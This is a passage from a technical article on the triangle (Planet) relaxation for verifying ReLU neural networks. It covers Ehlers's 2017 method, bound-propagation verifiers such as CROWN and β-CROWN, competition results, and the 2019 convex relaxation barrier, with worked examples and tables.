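# The triangle (Planet) relaxation in neural network verification

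## The verification problem and Ehlers's triangle relaxation of 2017

The triangle relaxation is a technique for proving limits on what a neural network can output. It replaces each of the network's nonlinear functions with three linear inequalities. A verifier can then bound the output by solving a linear program (LP), which means minimising or maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. Rüdiger Ehlers introduced the technique in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) as part of a verification program named Planet. Many later verifiers solve the same LP or a looser and faster version of it, although researchers found in 2019 that the LP's bounds are often far from the true limits.

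The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum x through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x). The ReLU is off when x is negative and outputs 0, and it is on when x is positive and outputs x. Verification begins once training has set the weights and they no longer change.

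### The verification problem

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) states the problem as proving, for a network f, a bounded input region C and an output property P, that P holds for f(x) whenever x lies in C.

Image recognition is the standard example. A classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel intensities and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to an image can change the prediction, and the altered images are called adversarial examples. To rule them out around a particular picture of a handwritten 3, let C contain every image in which no pixel differs from the picture by more than some ε, and let P state that the score for 3 exceeds all the others. If P holds for every image in C, the classifier is robust at that picture. No number of failed attacks can prove this. Tjeng, Xiao and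 Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new kinds of attack defeated several defences that had looked successful when published.

For a single rival class, say 4, the verifier considers the minimum over C of the score for 3 minus the score for 4. If this minimum is positive, the network classifies no image in C as a 4. If it is negative, the image that attains it is an adversarial example. The verifier doesn't need the exact minimum to rule out class 4, since any proven lower bound above zero is enough.

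The ReLUs make the minimum hard to find. Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's sum x always lies between l and u while the input stays in C; these are its pre-activation bounds. If u ≤ 0 the ReLU is off throughout the region, and if l ≥ 0 it is on throughout, so in either case it acts as a linear function. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to consider both the on and off cases. Fixing one case for every unstable neuron makes the whole network linear, so one LP is enough for that combination. But N unstable neurons have up to 2^N combinations, which is about 10^15 LPs for only 50 neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so a verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would show that P = NP. In practice there are often far fewer combinations because, as Tjeng and colleagues found, a large fraction of ReLUs can be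 stable over a small region.

Verifiers handle this in two ways. A complete verifier analyses the network's exact behaviour and settles every query if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier uses a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every behaviour of the network. Any bound proved on the larger set also holds for the network, but the verifier may fail to prove a true property because the set includes points that no real input produces. A complete verifier also leaves queries open if it runs out of time.

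### Three inequalities for one ReLU

Over the interval from l to u, the graph of y = max(0, x) is a bent line. It runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). An LP cannot represent it, because the points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities always form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The segment from (l, 0) to (u, u) leaves the graph at once. The best an LP can do is to work with a convex set around the graph, and Ehlers uses the one that these inequalities define:

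y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The two lower limits hold because max(0, x) is never less than 0 or less than x. The upper limit is the straight line through the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies below this line between them. The three limits enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base along the horizontal axis has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −lu/2.

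The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it. All three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the whole triangle. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in the same year, used a weaker upper limit, y ≤ u. For l = −1 and u = 1, that limit gives a region of area 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the triangle.

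The error is largest at the bend, x = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle reaches up to −lu/(u − l). Halving both bounds halves that height and cuts the area to a quarter, which is why so much verification work goes into finding tight values of l and u.

This optimality covers only the relation between a single ReLU's x and y. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that it no longer holds when the inputs that make up x are considered. Take a neuron with x = x1 + x2 − 1.5, where x1 and x2 both range over [0, 1]. Then l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and the upper edge of the triangle is y ≤ (x1 + x2)/4. At the corner x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the neuron is off and outputs 0, but the triangle admits values up to 0.25. The convex hull in the three variables x1, x2 and y admits only 0 there, because a corner of a square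 is not an average of other points in the square.

Ehlers also gave linear constraints for MaxPool nodes, which output the largest of their inputs, and described them as the tightest possible. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) agree with him about the ReLU but correctly disagree about MaxPool. For two inputs between 0 and 1, his upper constraint only limits the output to at most their sum, which is 2 when both inputs are 1, even though the output is then 1.

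Integer programming arrives at the same triangle from another direction. A mixed-integer program is an LP in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with one extra variable z, equal to 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

With z = 0 the constraints force y = 0 and x ≤ 0, the off case. With z = 1 they force y = x and x ≥ 0, the on case. So the encoding is exact, and all of the difficulty sits in the demand that z be a whole number. Solvers usually start by dropping that demand and letting z take any value from 0 to 1. What is left can be found by eliminating z. From y ≤ uz it follows that z is at least y/u. The other upper limit is y ≤ x − l + lz, and since l is negative it is loosest when z is as small as possible, so put z = y/u:

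y ≤ x − l + ly/u, hence y(u − l)/u ≤ x − l, hence y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

That is the upper edge of the triangle. Conversely, every point of the triangle satisfies the relaxed constraints with z = y/u. Tjeng and colleagues mention the equivalence in a footnote, and Gokavarapu (2025) writes out the proof in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*.

An integer-programming solver therefore solves the triangle relaxation before it makes any decisions, provided the encoding uses the real l and u. Several early verifiers used −M and M instead, where M is the larger of −l and u. If l = −1 and u = 3, this increases the triangle's area from 1.5 to 4.5.

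### Finding the bounds l and u

Planet computes its first bounds with interval arithmetic. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound, and highest when these are reversed. Planet applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting interval and moves on to the next layer. This takes almost no computation. The bounds are exact for the first layer, where the inputs vary independently, but in later layers the method treats neurons as independent even though they share the same inputs, so the intervals become too wide.

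Planet uses these bounds to write the triangle constraints for each unstable neuron, then combines all the network's constraints into one LP. It solves that LP twice for every node, once to minimise the node's value and once to maximise it. This usually tightens the bounds, which makes the triangles smaller and the LP tighter, so Planet repeats the process. Ehlers stops when a round changes the bounds by less than 1.0 in total, or after 5,000 updates on large networks, provided every node has had at least three.

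A small network shows what each step buys. The larger of two numbers can be written as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

which is a network with a single ReLU. Let x1 and x2 range over [0, 1]. The true maximum of the output is 1. Interval arithmetic puts x1 − x2 in [−1, 1], the ReLU in [0, 1] and the output at no more than 1 + 1 = 2; it has no way to register that x2 cannot be large in both places at once. The triangle keeps that link. Its upper edge is y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which peaks at 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use this calculation to show that the triangle can be inexact even on a function as plain as the maximum. The loss occurs where one would expect, at x1 − x2 = 0, the bend of the ReLU.

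More rounds of tightening alone do not help here, because −1 and 1 are already the exact bounds on x1 − x2. But Planet also adds the specification to the LP, as linear constraints that a counterexample would have to satisfy. Suppose the aim is to prove that the output stays below 1.2. A counterexample has an output of at least 1.2, so (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≥ 1.2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4. Neither input exceeds 1, so they differ by at most 0.6. With bounds of −0.6 and 0.6 the triangle shrinks, and the same reasoning gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8 and a difference of at most 0.2. In the next round the output cannot exceed 1.1, so no counterexample exists, whereas the plain triangle only proves an upper bound of 1.5.

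On other networks the triangle gives the exact bound. Bunel and colleagues use the running example y = −a − b, with a = ReLU(x1 + x2), b = ReLU(−x1 − x2) and both inputs in [−2, 2], and want to prove y > −5. Interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −8. The upper edges of the two triangles are a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x1 − x2 + 4)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which is the true minimum.

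### How Planet reaches a definite answer

The relaxation alone is incomplete, as the maximum network shows. Planet is complete because it combines the LP with a search over cases. The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. Variables record whether each ReLU is on or off, and the solver fixes them one at a time.

Before each new decision, Planet uses the LP to check the choices made so far. The LP represents neurons with a fixed case by their exact linear behaviour and the rest by their triangles. If it has no solution, no way of fixing the remaining neurons can produce a counterexample, so Planet rules out all of those combinations at once. It records the conflict as a new clause so that the search never tries them again. A shorter clause excludes more combinations, so Planet looks for a small group of choices that conflict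 on their own. It loosens every choice by an adjustable amount, minimises the total loosening, makes the choice that needed the most loosening strict again, and repeats until the LP has no solution. Only the strict choices go into the clause. Planet also propagates the intervals through the network after each decision, which often fixes further neurons without calling the LP solver.

Once the search has fixed every neuron, no triangles remain, so any solution to the LP is a genuine counterexample. If the search runs out of combinations without finding one, the property holds. The maximum network has only two cases. The output is x1 when the ReLU is on and x2 when it is off, and neither exceeds 1. Bunel and colleagues later classed this procedure as a form of branch and bound, and noted as a weakness that Planet has no rule of its own for choosing which neuron to fix next.

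Planet's completeness applies to real arithmetic, but the tool computes in double precision, with a safety margin of 0.0001 in its comparisons. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, observe that complete verifiers in general do not guarantee their results for floating-point arithmetic, which deployed networks use.

### Ehlers's tests

Ehlers ran two case studies on a laptop processor with a single thread. In one, a small network predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has a layer of 40 linear nodes, a MaxPool layer and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 example situations, he searched for the largest input disturbance that leaves the prediction unchanged, which produced 500 verification queries. He also gave the same queries to Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, and to Yices, a general-purpose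 solver for logic combined with arithmetic.

Yices and Gurobi were both too slow for practical use on the plain encoding. Both sped up greatly once Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. This is good evidence that most of Planet's speed came from the relaxation and rather little from its specialised search, especially since Planet used GLPK, a free LP solver much less optimised than Gurobi. The test does not isolate the effect of the triangle, though, because the added constraints included those for the MaxPool nodes and used bounds that Planet had already tightened over multiple rounds.

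The other study used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The network had 1,341 nodes by Ehlers's count and classified 95.05% of the test images correctly. Its 18 ReLU nodes had two possible cases each and its 48 MaxPool nodes had 16 each, which makes 2^18 × 16^48, or 2^210, combinations (the paper prints 2^162). Ehlers asked whether any image would score higher as a 2 than as every other digit by a given margin, and whether noise could make the network classify one particular 3 as a 4.

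| Query | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An image that scores as a 2 by a margin of 20 | Found | 4 min 25 s |
| The same, margin 30 | Found | 32 min 35 s |
| The same, margin 35 | Unsettled | Stopped after 4 h |
| The same, margin 50 | Proved not to exist | 4 min 41 s |
| The 3 read as a 4, each pixel within ±8% | Proved impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| The same, within ±12% | Unsettled | Stopped after 4 h |
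| The 3 read as a 4, noise differing by at most 5% between adjacent pixels | Proved impossible | 9 min 2 s |

In the margin queries, a margin of 50 is so far out of reach that even a loose relaxation excludes it, while images with a margin of 20 exist and can be found. Around 35, the relaxation is too loose to exclude anything early, so the search has to work through the cases. Wider noise probably makes queries harder for the same reason, since a larger region means wider bounds and larger triangles. The successful noise proofs cover only a single image and a single wrong answer, and the ±8% and ±12% queries left the pixels near the border unchanged.

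Ehlers called the method fragile and prone to timeouts on difficult properties. He had to cut down the LeNet architecture, a well-known digit recogniser, to run the study. On the original network, a single LP for the lower bound of one variable took more than 30 minutes, and Planet needs two LPs per node before its search starts.

### One relaxation, several names

The relaxation has no settled name in the literature. "Planet relaxation" comes from the tool and was already in use in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the preliminary version of the paper by Bunel and colleagues. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) still uses it when building the matching triangle for the leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural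 Networks* (2019) uses "triangle relaxation", while Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) write "Δ-relaxation" in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. "1-ReLU" comes from work that relaxes k neurons jointly, where the triangle is the case k = 1.

Papers also differ in whom they credit for the relaxation. Baader and colleagues, for instance, cite Eric Wong and Zico Kolter for it and mention Ehlers only as the author of an early complete verifier. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, posted in November 2017, some months after Ehlers's paper, uses the same three inequalities. Its published version acknowledges that Ehlers had used the relaxation as a step within exact verification. Wong and Kolter instead dropped the search over cases, took the bound from the relaxation as the final answer, and trained networks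 to improve that bound. Researchers who work on training or on fast incomplete verifiers probably first met the triangle in their paper.

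## How fast verifiers have used the triangle since 2018

Solving Planet's two LPs per neuron becomes slow on large networks. Salman and colleagues roughly estimate that even one LP per neuron, for a network of 10,000 neurons and ten images, would take more than 11 days at ten seconds for each of the 100,000 LPs. The LPs for later layers are slower because each one includes all the layers before it. LP solvers also gain little from graphics processors (GPUs), the parallel hardware that usually runs neural networks. The fast verifiers that followed Planet therefore loosen the triangle slightly, so that they can compute bounds with much the same arithmetic as the network itself.

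### One lower line instead of two

The triangle has one upper limit but two lower ones, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The shortcut keeps the upper line and replaces the lower two with a single line:

y ≥ αx, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

For any α between 0 and 1, the line αx stays on or below the ReLU, since αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. Replacing the triangle's two lower edges with this line gives a region that contains the triangle, so the bounds it gives are still valid. With one line above and one below, a verifier can bound the output by substitution alone, which is called bound propagation.

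To find a lower bound on an output f, the verifier starts at the last layer, where f is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, and works backwards:

1. Where a ReLU output y has a positive coefficient, replace it with its lower line αx, because a smaller y makes f smaller. Where the coefficient is negative, use the upper line, because then a larger y makes f smaller. Stable neurons need no approximation.
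2. The result is a linear function of that layer's sums x. Write each x as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms. Coefficients can change sign here, so the verifier picks the next set of lines only after collecting.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise this linear function over the input region. If every pixel may move by up to ε, the minimum is the function's value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

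For an upper bound on f, the two lines swap roles.

For example, let f = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), with a and b in [−1, 1]. Both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so the triangle's upper line is y = (x + 2)/2. To bound f from below, the first ReLU gets the lower line y = αx because its coefficient is +1. Here α = 0, so it contributes 0. The second ReLU gets the upper line because its coefficient is −1. Therefore f ≥ −(a − b + 2)/2. This bound is lowest at a = 1, b = −1, where it equals −2, the true minimum of f.

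The verifier finds l and u for each hidden neuron in the same way, by treating that neuron as the output of a shorter network. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. They also note that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as solving the two-line relaxation with an LP solver. With l and u fixed, the bound can therefore be looser than the triangle's only because the two lower limits are merged into one, and how much looser depends on α.

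### Four methods, two choices of slope

Fast-Lin and DeepZ, both from 2018, set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. The two lines are then parallel and enclose a parallelogram of area −lu, twice the area of the triangle.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) choose α = 0 or α = 1 separately for each neuron. The region has area u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so they choose 0 if −l is larger than u and 1 if u is larger. For l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1, compared with 1.5 for the triangle and 3 for the parallelogram. For any l < 0 < u, the smaller of the α = 0 and α = 1 regions is never larger than the parallelogram.

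Different research groups developed Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly from different starting points, but Salman and colleagues found that Fast-Lin produces numerically the same bounds as DeepZ, and CROWN the same bounds as DeepPoly. CROWN and DeepPoly generally verify more than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Within each pair, the remaining differences are practical. For example, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding.

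### The Wong–Kolter dual and training

Wong and Kolter reached the same kind of bound through the dual of the triangle LP. The dual of a minimisation LP is a maximisation problem in which any feasible point gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter used a formula that produces one feasible point in a single backward pass through the layers, without solving the dual to its optimum. Salman and colleagues showed that this pass is backward substitution in another notation, because the dual variables are, up to sign, the coefficients that the substitution computes. With the slope u/(u − l), the result is Fast-Lin's bound.

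The bound comes from a short chain of simple operations, so a training program can compute how it changes with each network weight. Wong and Kolter therefore trained networks on the bound, adjusting the weights until even the worst case that the relaxation allows is classified correctly.

Salman and colleagues compared training on Wong and Kolter's bound with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. They used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and let each pixel change by up to 0.1. They measured the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some allowed change. For the adversarially trained network, the bound gave an upper limit of 71.34% on the robust error, while an exact integer-programming solver with an hour per image placed it between 16.25% and 34.37%. For the network trained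 on the bound, the upper limit was 18.32%, and the solver finished every image in time and found a robust error of exactly 14.45%.

So a loose relaxation can give good bounds on a network trained to suit it. That network's error on unaltered images was only slightly higher here, at 4.09% against 3.33%. The extra error rises steeply with the size of the perturbation. At 0.3 per pixel, the network trained on the bound got 39.22% of unaltered images wrong.

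### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

A fixed rule sets α from only one neuron's l and u, but the best slope also depends on the rest of the network. An example is f = ReLU(x) − x/2 with x in [−1, 1], where a second neuron that is always on can supply the −x/2. This function equals |x|/2, so its true minimum is 0.

The triangle gives a lower bound of exactly 0 on f. Its constraint y ≥ 0 implies f ≥ −x/2, and y ≥ x implies f ≥ x/2. At every x, at least one of these bounds is nonnegative. A single lower line y ≥ αx gives only f ≥ (α − 1/2)x. Setting α to 0 or 1, as CROWN and DeepPoly do, gives a lower bound of −1/2, while α = 1/2 gives 0.

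Fast-Lin's slope happens to be 1/2 here, and all three regions have the same area. But a region with a smaller area can give a worse bound. If x ranges over [−1, 2] instead, CROWN's region has area 1.5 and gives a bound of −1/2, while Fast-Lin's has area 2 and gives −1/6. The best slope is still 1/2, which neither method uses.

α-CROWN searches for the slopes instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, start from a quick heuristic choice, compute how the output bound changes with each α, move every α a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and push any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. They repeat this for a set number of steps. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so stopping early costs only tightness. On a GPU, the process can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

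How the result compares with the triangle LP depends on the hidden neurons' intermediate bounds, l and u. If both methods use the same fixed l and u, the best possible slopes give exactly the LP's bound. This is because an LP solver combines the two lower limits by weighting them, and weights of 1 − α on y ≥ 0 and α on y ≥ x give y ≥ αx, so one line with the right slope can replace both. Gradient steps may not reach the best slopes, and the bound is then slightly looser than the LP's.

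α-CROWN can beat the LP when it re-optimises the intermediate bounds as well. Those bounds also come from backward substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and improving them shrinks the triangles further on. An LP solver has to treat l and u as constants, because the problem stops being linear if they vary. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN soon overtakes an LP built on the initial, cheaply computed l and u. When they rebuild the LP with α-CROWN's improved bounds, the LP is slightly ahead again. The advantage is thus over an LP with poor intermediate bounds, which is what most complete verifiers were using at the time. α-CROWN can't beat the full method with fresh LPs for every neuron, since each of that method's intermediate bounds is already the best that the earlier triangles allow.

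### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, the verifier is incomplete. Branch and bound, the category in which Bunel and colleagues placed Planet, makes it complete by splitting unstable neurons at zero, which removes their triangles. The verifier computes a lower bound on f in each half of a split, x ≥ 0 and x < 0, discards any half where that bound is positive, and splits another neuron in each remaining half.

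With an LP solver this works without further changes, because the condition x ≥ 0 simply joins the other constraints. Plain bound propagation makes use of the neuron's new linear form but drops the condition itself. Take f = ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1] again, in the half where x ≥ 0. There f = x/2, but the last step of backward substitution minimises over the whole input region and returns −1/2, at x = −1, which is outside the half. (Here one could just shorten the input interval, but a condition on a neuron deep inside a network rarely corresponds to a simple range of inputs.)

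Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete. It can split every neuron and still fail to settle the query, because it cannot detect that no input satisfies some combinations of cases. Their verifier calls an LP solver when this happens.

β-CROWN removes the need for that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give each split neuron a multiplier β ≥ 0 and subtract βx from the expression in the half where x ≥ 0. Within that half this can only lower the expression, so the bound stays valid. In the example it gives x/2 − βx, and β = 1/2 raises the bound from −1/2 to the true value, 0. In the other half the method adds βx instead. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps together with α.

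For fixed l and u, Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give exactly the bound of the triangle LP with all split conditions. The multipliers β also let the verifier detect contradictory cases. Suppose one neuron has the sum x and is off, so x < 0, and another has the sum x − 0.5 and is on, so x ≥ 0.5. The method adds βx for the first and subtracts β(x − 0.5) for the second, which leaves +0.5β. The bound therefore grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier can discard the case. This makes β-CROWN with branch and bound complete without an LP solver.

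Wang and colleagues tested it on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour each. All three verifiers in the table use essentially the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds.

| Bounding method | Base network: mean time | Timeouts | Mean branches | Deep network: mean time | Timeouts | Mean branches |
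|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | 2,368 s | 36% | 1,021 | 2,751 s | 39% | 401 |
| α-CROWN, with an LP when stuck | 695 s | 17% | 119,523 | 106 s | 1% | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 6% | 509,609 | 6 s | 0% | 205 |

On the Base network, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as the LP-based verifier in a tenth of the time, taking under half a millisecond per branch compared with more than two seconds. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since the LP solver ran on CPUs and β-CROWN ran on a GPU that handles many branches at once. However, the LP method could not have made much use of the GPU.

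A user can also stop the search early and keep the best bound found so far. On a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, CROWN proved 15.8% of 1,000 test images robust. β-CROWN proved 72.7% robust in an average of 7 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could prove more than 73.2% robust.

### The leading verifiers in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) that the best tools are again GPU-based bound propagation methods with branch and bound. The 2026 main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

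| Verifier | Place | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Two lines, optimised slopes |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Two lines, optimised slopes; also zonotopes |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Not named by its team |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | Two lines, optimised slopes, no branching |

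The winner combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation), and uses integer programming on smaller networks. Vibecheck optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN. PyRAT relies on zonotopes, the family of shapes that includes DeepZ's parallelogram, so it probably uses that parallelogram or something close to it. NeuralSAT pairs bounding with a clause-learning search, as Planet did. At least the top two therefore still start from Ehlers's upper line and an adjustable lower one.

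SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the query. It proved 544 properties, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. Its lack of branching probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and entered only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

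Researchers are also applying optimised slopes to other activation functions. Kern and colleagues fix a slope and shift the line up or down until it stays on one side of the function between l and u. Their method handles functions such as GELU, which many language models use, and in their tests it verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, adapted α-CROWN to a network that reconstructs images from radio signals and whose activation function has a learned slope for negative inputs. They certified an error of at most 0.128, and the worst error they observed in tests with real transmitters was 0.082.

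Some queries remain hard, even on networks trained for robustness. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%) about six such image classifiers. On the hardest network, it timed out on 14%.

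## The convex relaxation barrier of 2019

By 2019 the fast verifiers could handle fairly large networks, but they often failed to prove robustness on images where no known attack succeeded. Their shortcuts might have been losing most of the precision, in which case a better algorithm for the triangle LP would recover it. Or the LP itself might have been loose, in which case no algorithm for solving it could help much. Salman and colleagues set out to find out which was true by solving the LP exactly, however much computation that took.

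### One limit for all layer-by-layer methods

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" describes a framework covering any verifier that replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, valid over the neuron's input range [l, u]. The tightest such pair encloses the convex hull of the function's graph, which for the ReLU is the triangle. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly fit the framework with looser bounds, so none of them can be tighter than the triangle LP when its l and u also come from triangle LPs.

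In 2018, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLU still in place, instead of relaxing the ReLU first. Salman and colleagues proved that this dual has the same optimal value as the tightest relaxation in the framework, so it gives no better bound. They also proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. This is standard theory for an LP, but their proof also covers curved relaxations of functions such as tanh.

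The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the maximum of two numbers in [0, 1] and has a triangle bound of 1.5, shows why. Write z for the ReLU's input. The dual drops the equation z = x1 − x2 and adds a penalty that is zero whenever the equation holds:

x2 + ReLU(z) + μ(x1 − x2 − z)

For any μ, the maximum of this expression over independently chosen x1 and x2 in [0, 1] and z in [−1, 1] is an upper bound on the output. The part with x1 and x2 is μx1 + (1 − μ)x2, which is at most 1 when μ lies between 0 and 1. The remaining part, ReLU(z) − μz, is largest at z = −1 or z = 1, where it equals μ or 1 − μ respectively. The bound is smallest when μ = 1/2, where it is again 1.5.

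The exact ReLU made no difference because the dual only optimises linear functions of a neuron's input and output. A linear function has the same maximum over the triangle as over the ReLU's graph, since the triangle's corners all lie on the graph.

Salman and colleagues call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax one activation function at a time over its own interval. The convex hull of the whole network's behaviour is generally smaller than the set the triangles jointly allow. Methods that approximate this hull more closely, or that split into cases, are outside the framework.

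### Solving the LP exactly

The theoretical limit would matter little if it were close to the exact answer, so Salman and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call LP-ALL. It computes l and u for every hidden neuron with exact LPs, then solves a final LP for each rival class. The experiments involved around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

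"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" compared LP-ALL with Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, called greedy in the paper. Both verifiers give an upper limit on the robust error. The lower limit came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an image a small step in the direction that most harms the classification and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Each successful attack proves that an image is not robust. An exact integer-programming solver with an hour per image gave both limits.

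The table covers MLP-B, the small digit classifier from the earlier comparison of training methods.

| Training | ε | Attack, lower limit | Integer solver | LP-ALL, upper limit | Greedy, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
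| Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong–Kolter bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, solving the LP exactly lowers the upper bound on robust error by about 10 points. The true robust error is at most 34.37%, so the bound is still at least 27 points too high because of the triangle relaxation itself. Depending on the true value, the exact solution removes only 18% to 26% of the greedy bound's excess.

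The last row shows the opposite pattern. LP-ALL is within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer, so nearly all of the greedy bound's excess came from the shortcut. But this network misclassifies 39.22% of unaltered images, which makes the tight bound less useful.

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which a verifier could prove each image robust and the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On MNIST networks trained with the Wong–Kolter bound, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the mean attack radius was about 1.4 to 2.4 times the mean radius certified by LP-ALL, and training with the Wong–Kolter bound did not clearly reduce the ratio.

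These ratios are rougher than the robust-error figures because they are based on only ten images per dataset, and the attack may miss closer adversarial examples, which would make the verifier look worse than it is. The search for LP-ALL's radius also stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius, so it could miss small improvements. These limitations are unlikely to explain a factor of four or five, and the robust-error experiment, which uses a proven upper limit instead of an attack, supports the same conclusion.

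### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues suggest three causes but don't measure how much each contributes. One is that the relaxation gives every neuron its own interval and ignores which combinations of values can occur within a layer. For example, let a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1]. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range over [−2, 2], but when one of them is 2 the other must be 0. The true maximum of a + b is 2, but the upper edges of the two triangles add up to x1 + 2, which allows 3 when x1 = 1, even though the interval for each neuron's input is exact.

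Errors also build up with depth. Loose bounds in an early layer make the triangles larger in the next, which loosens the bounds there too. The distance results fit this explanation. On adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the mean attack radius was 1.9 times LP-ALL's mean certified radius with two hidden layers and 3.7 times with nine. Two networks are weak evidence for a trend, particularly as the nine-layer network also has more neurons in total.

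Finally, every unstable neuron adds some error of its own, which branch and bound removes by splitting the neuron.

### Training networks to suit a loose relaxation

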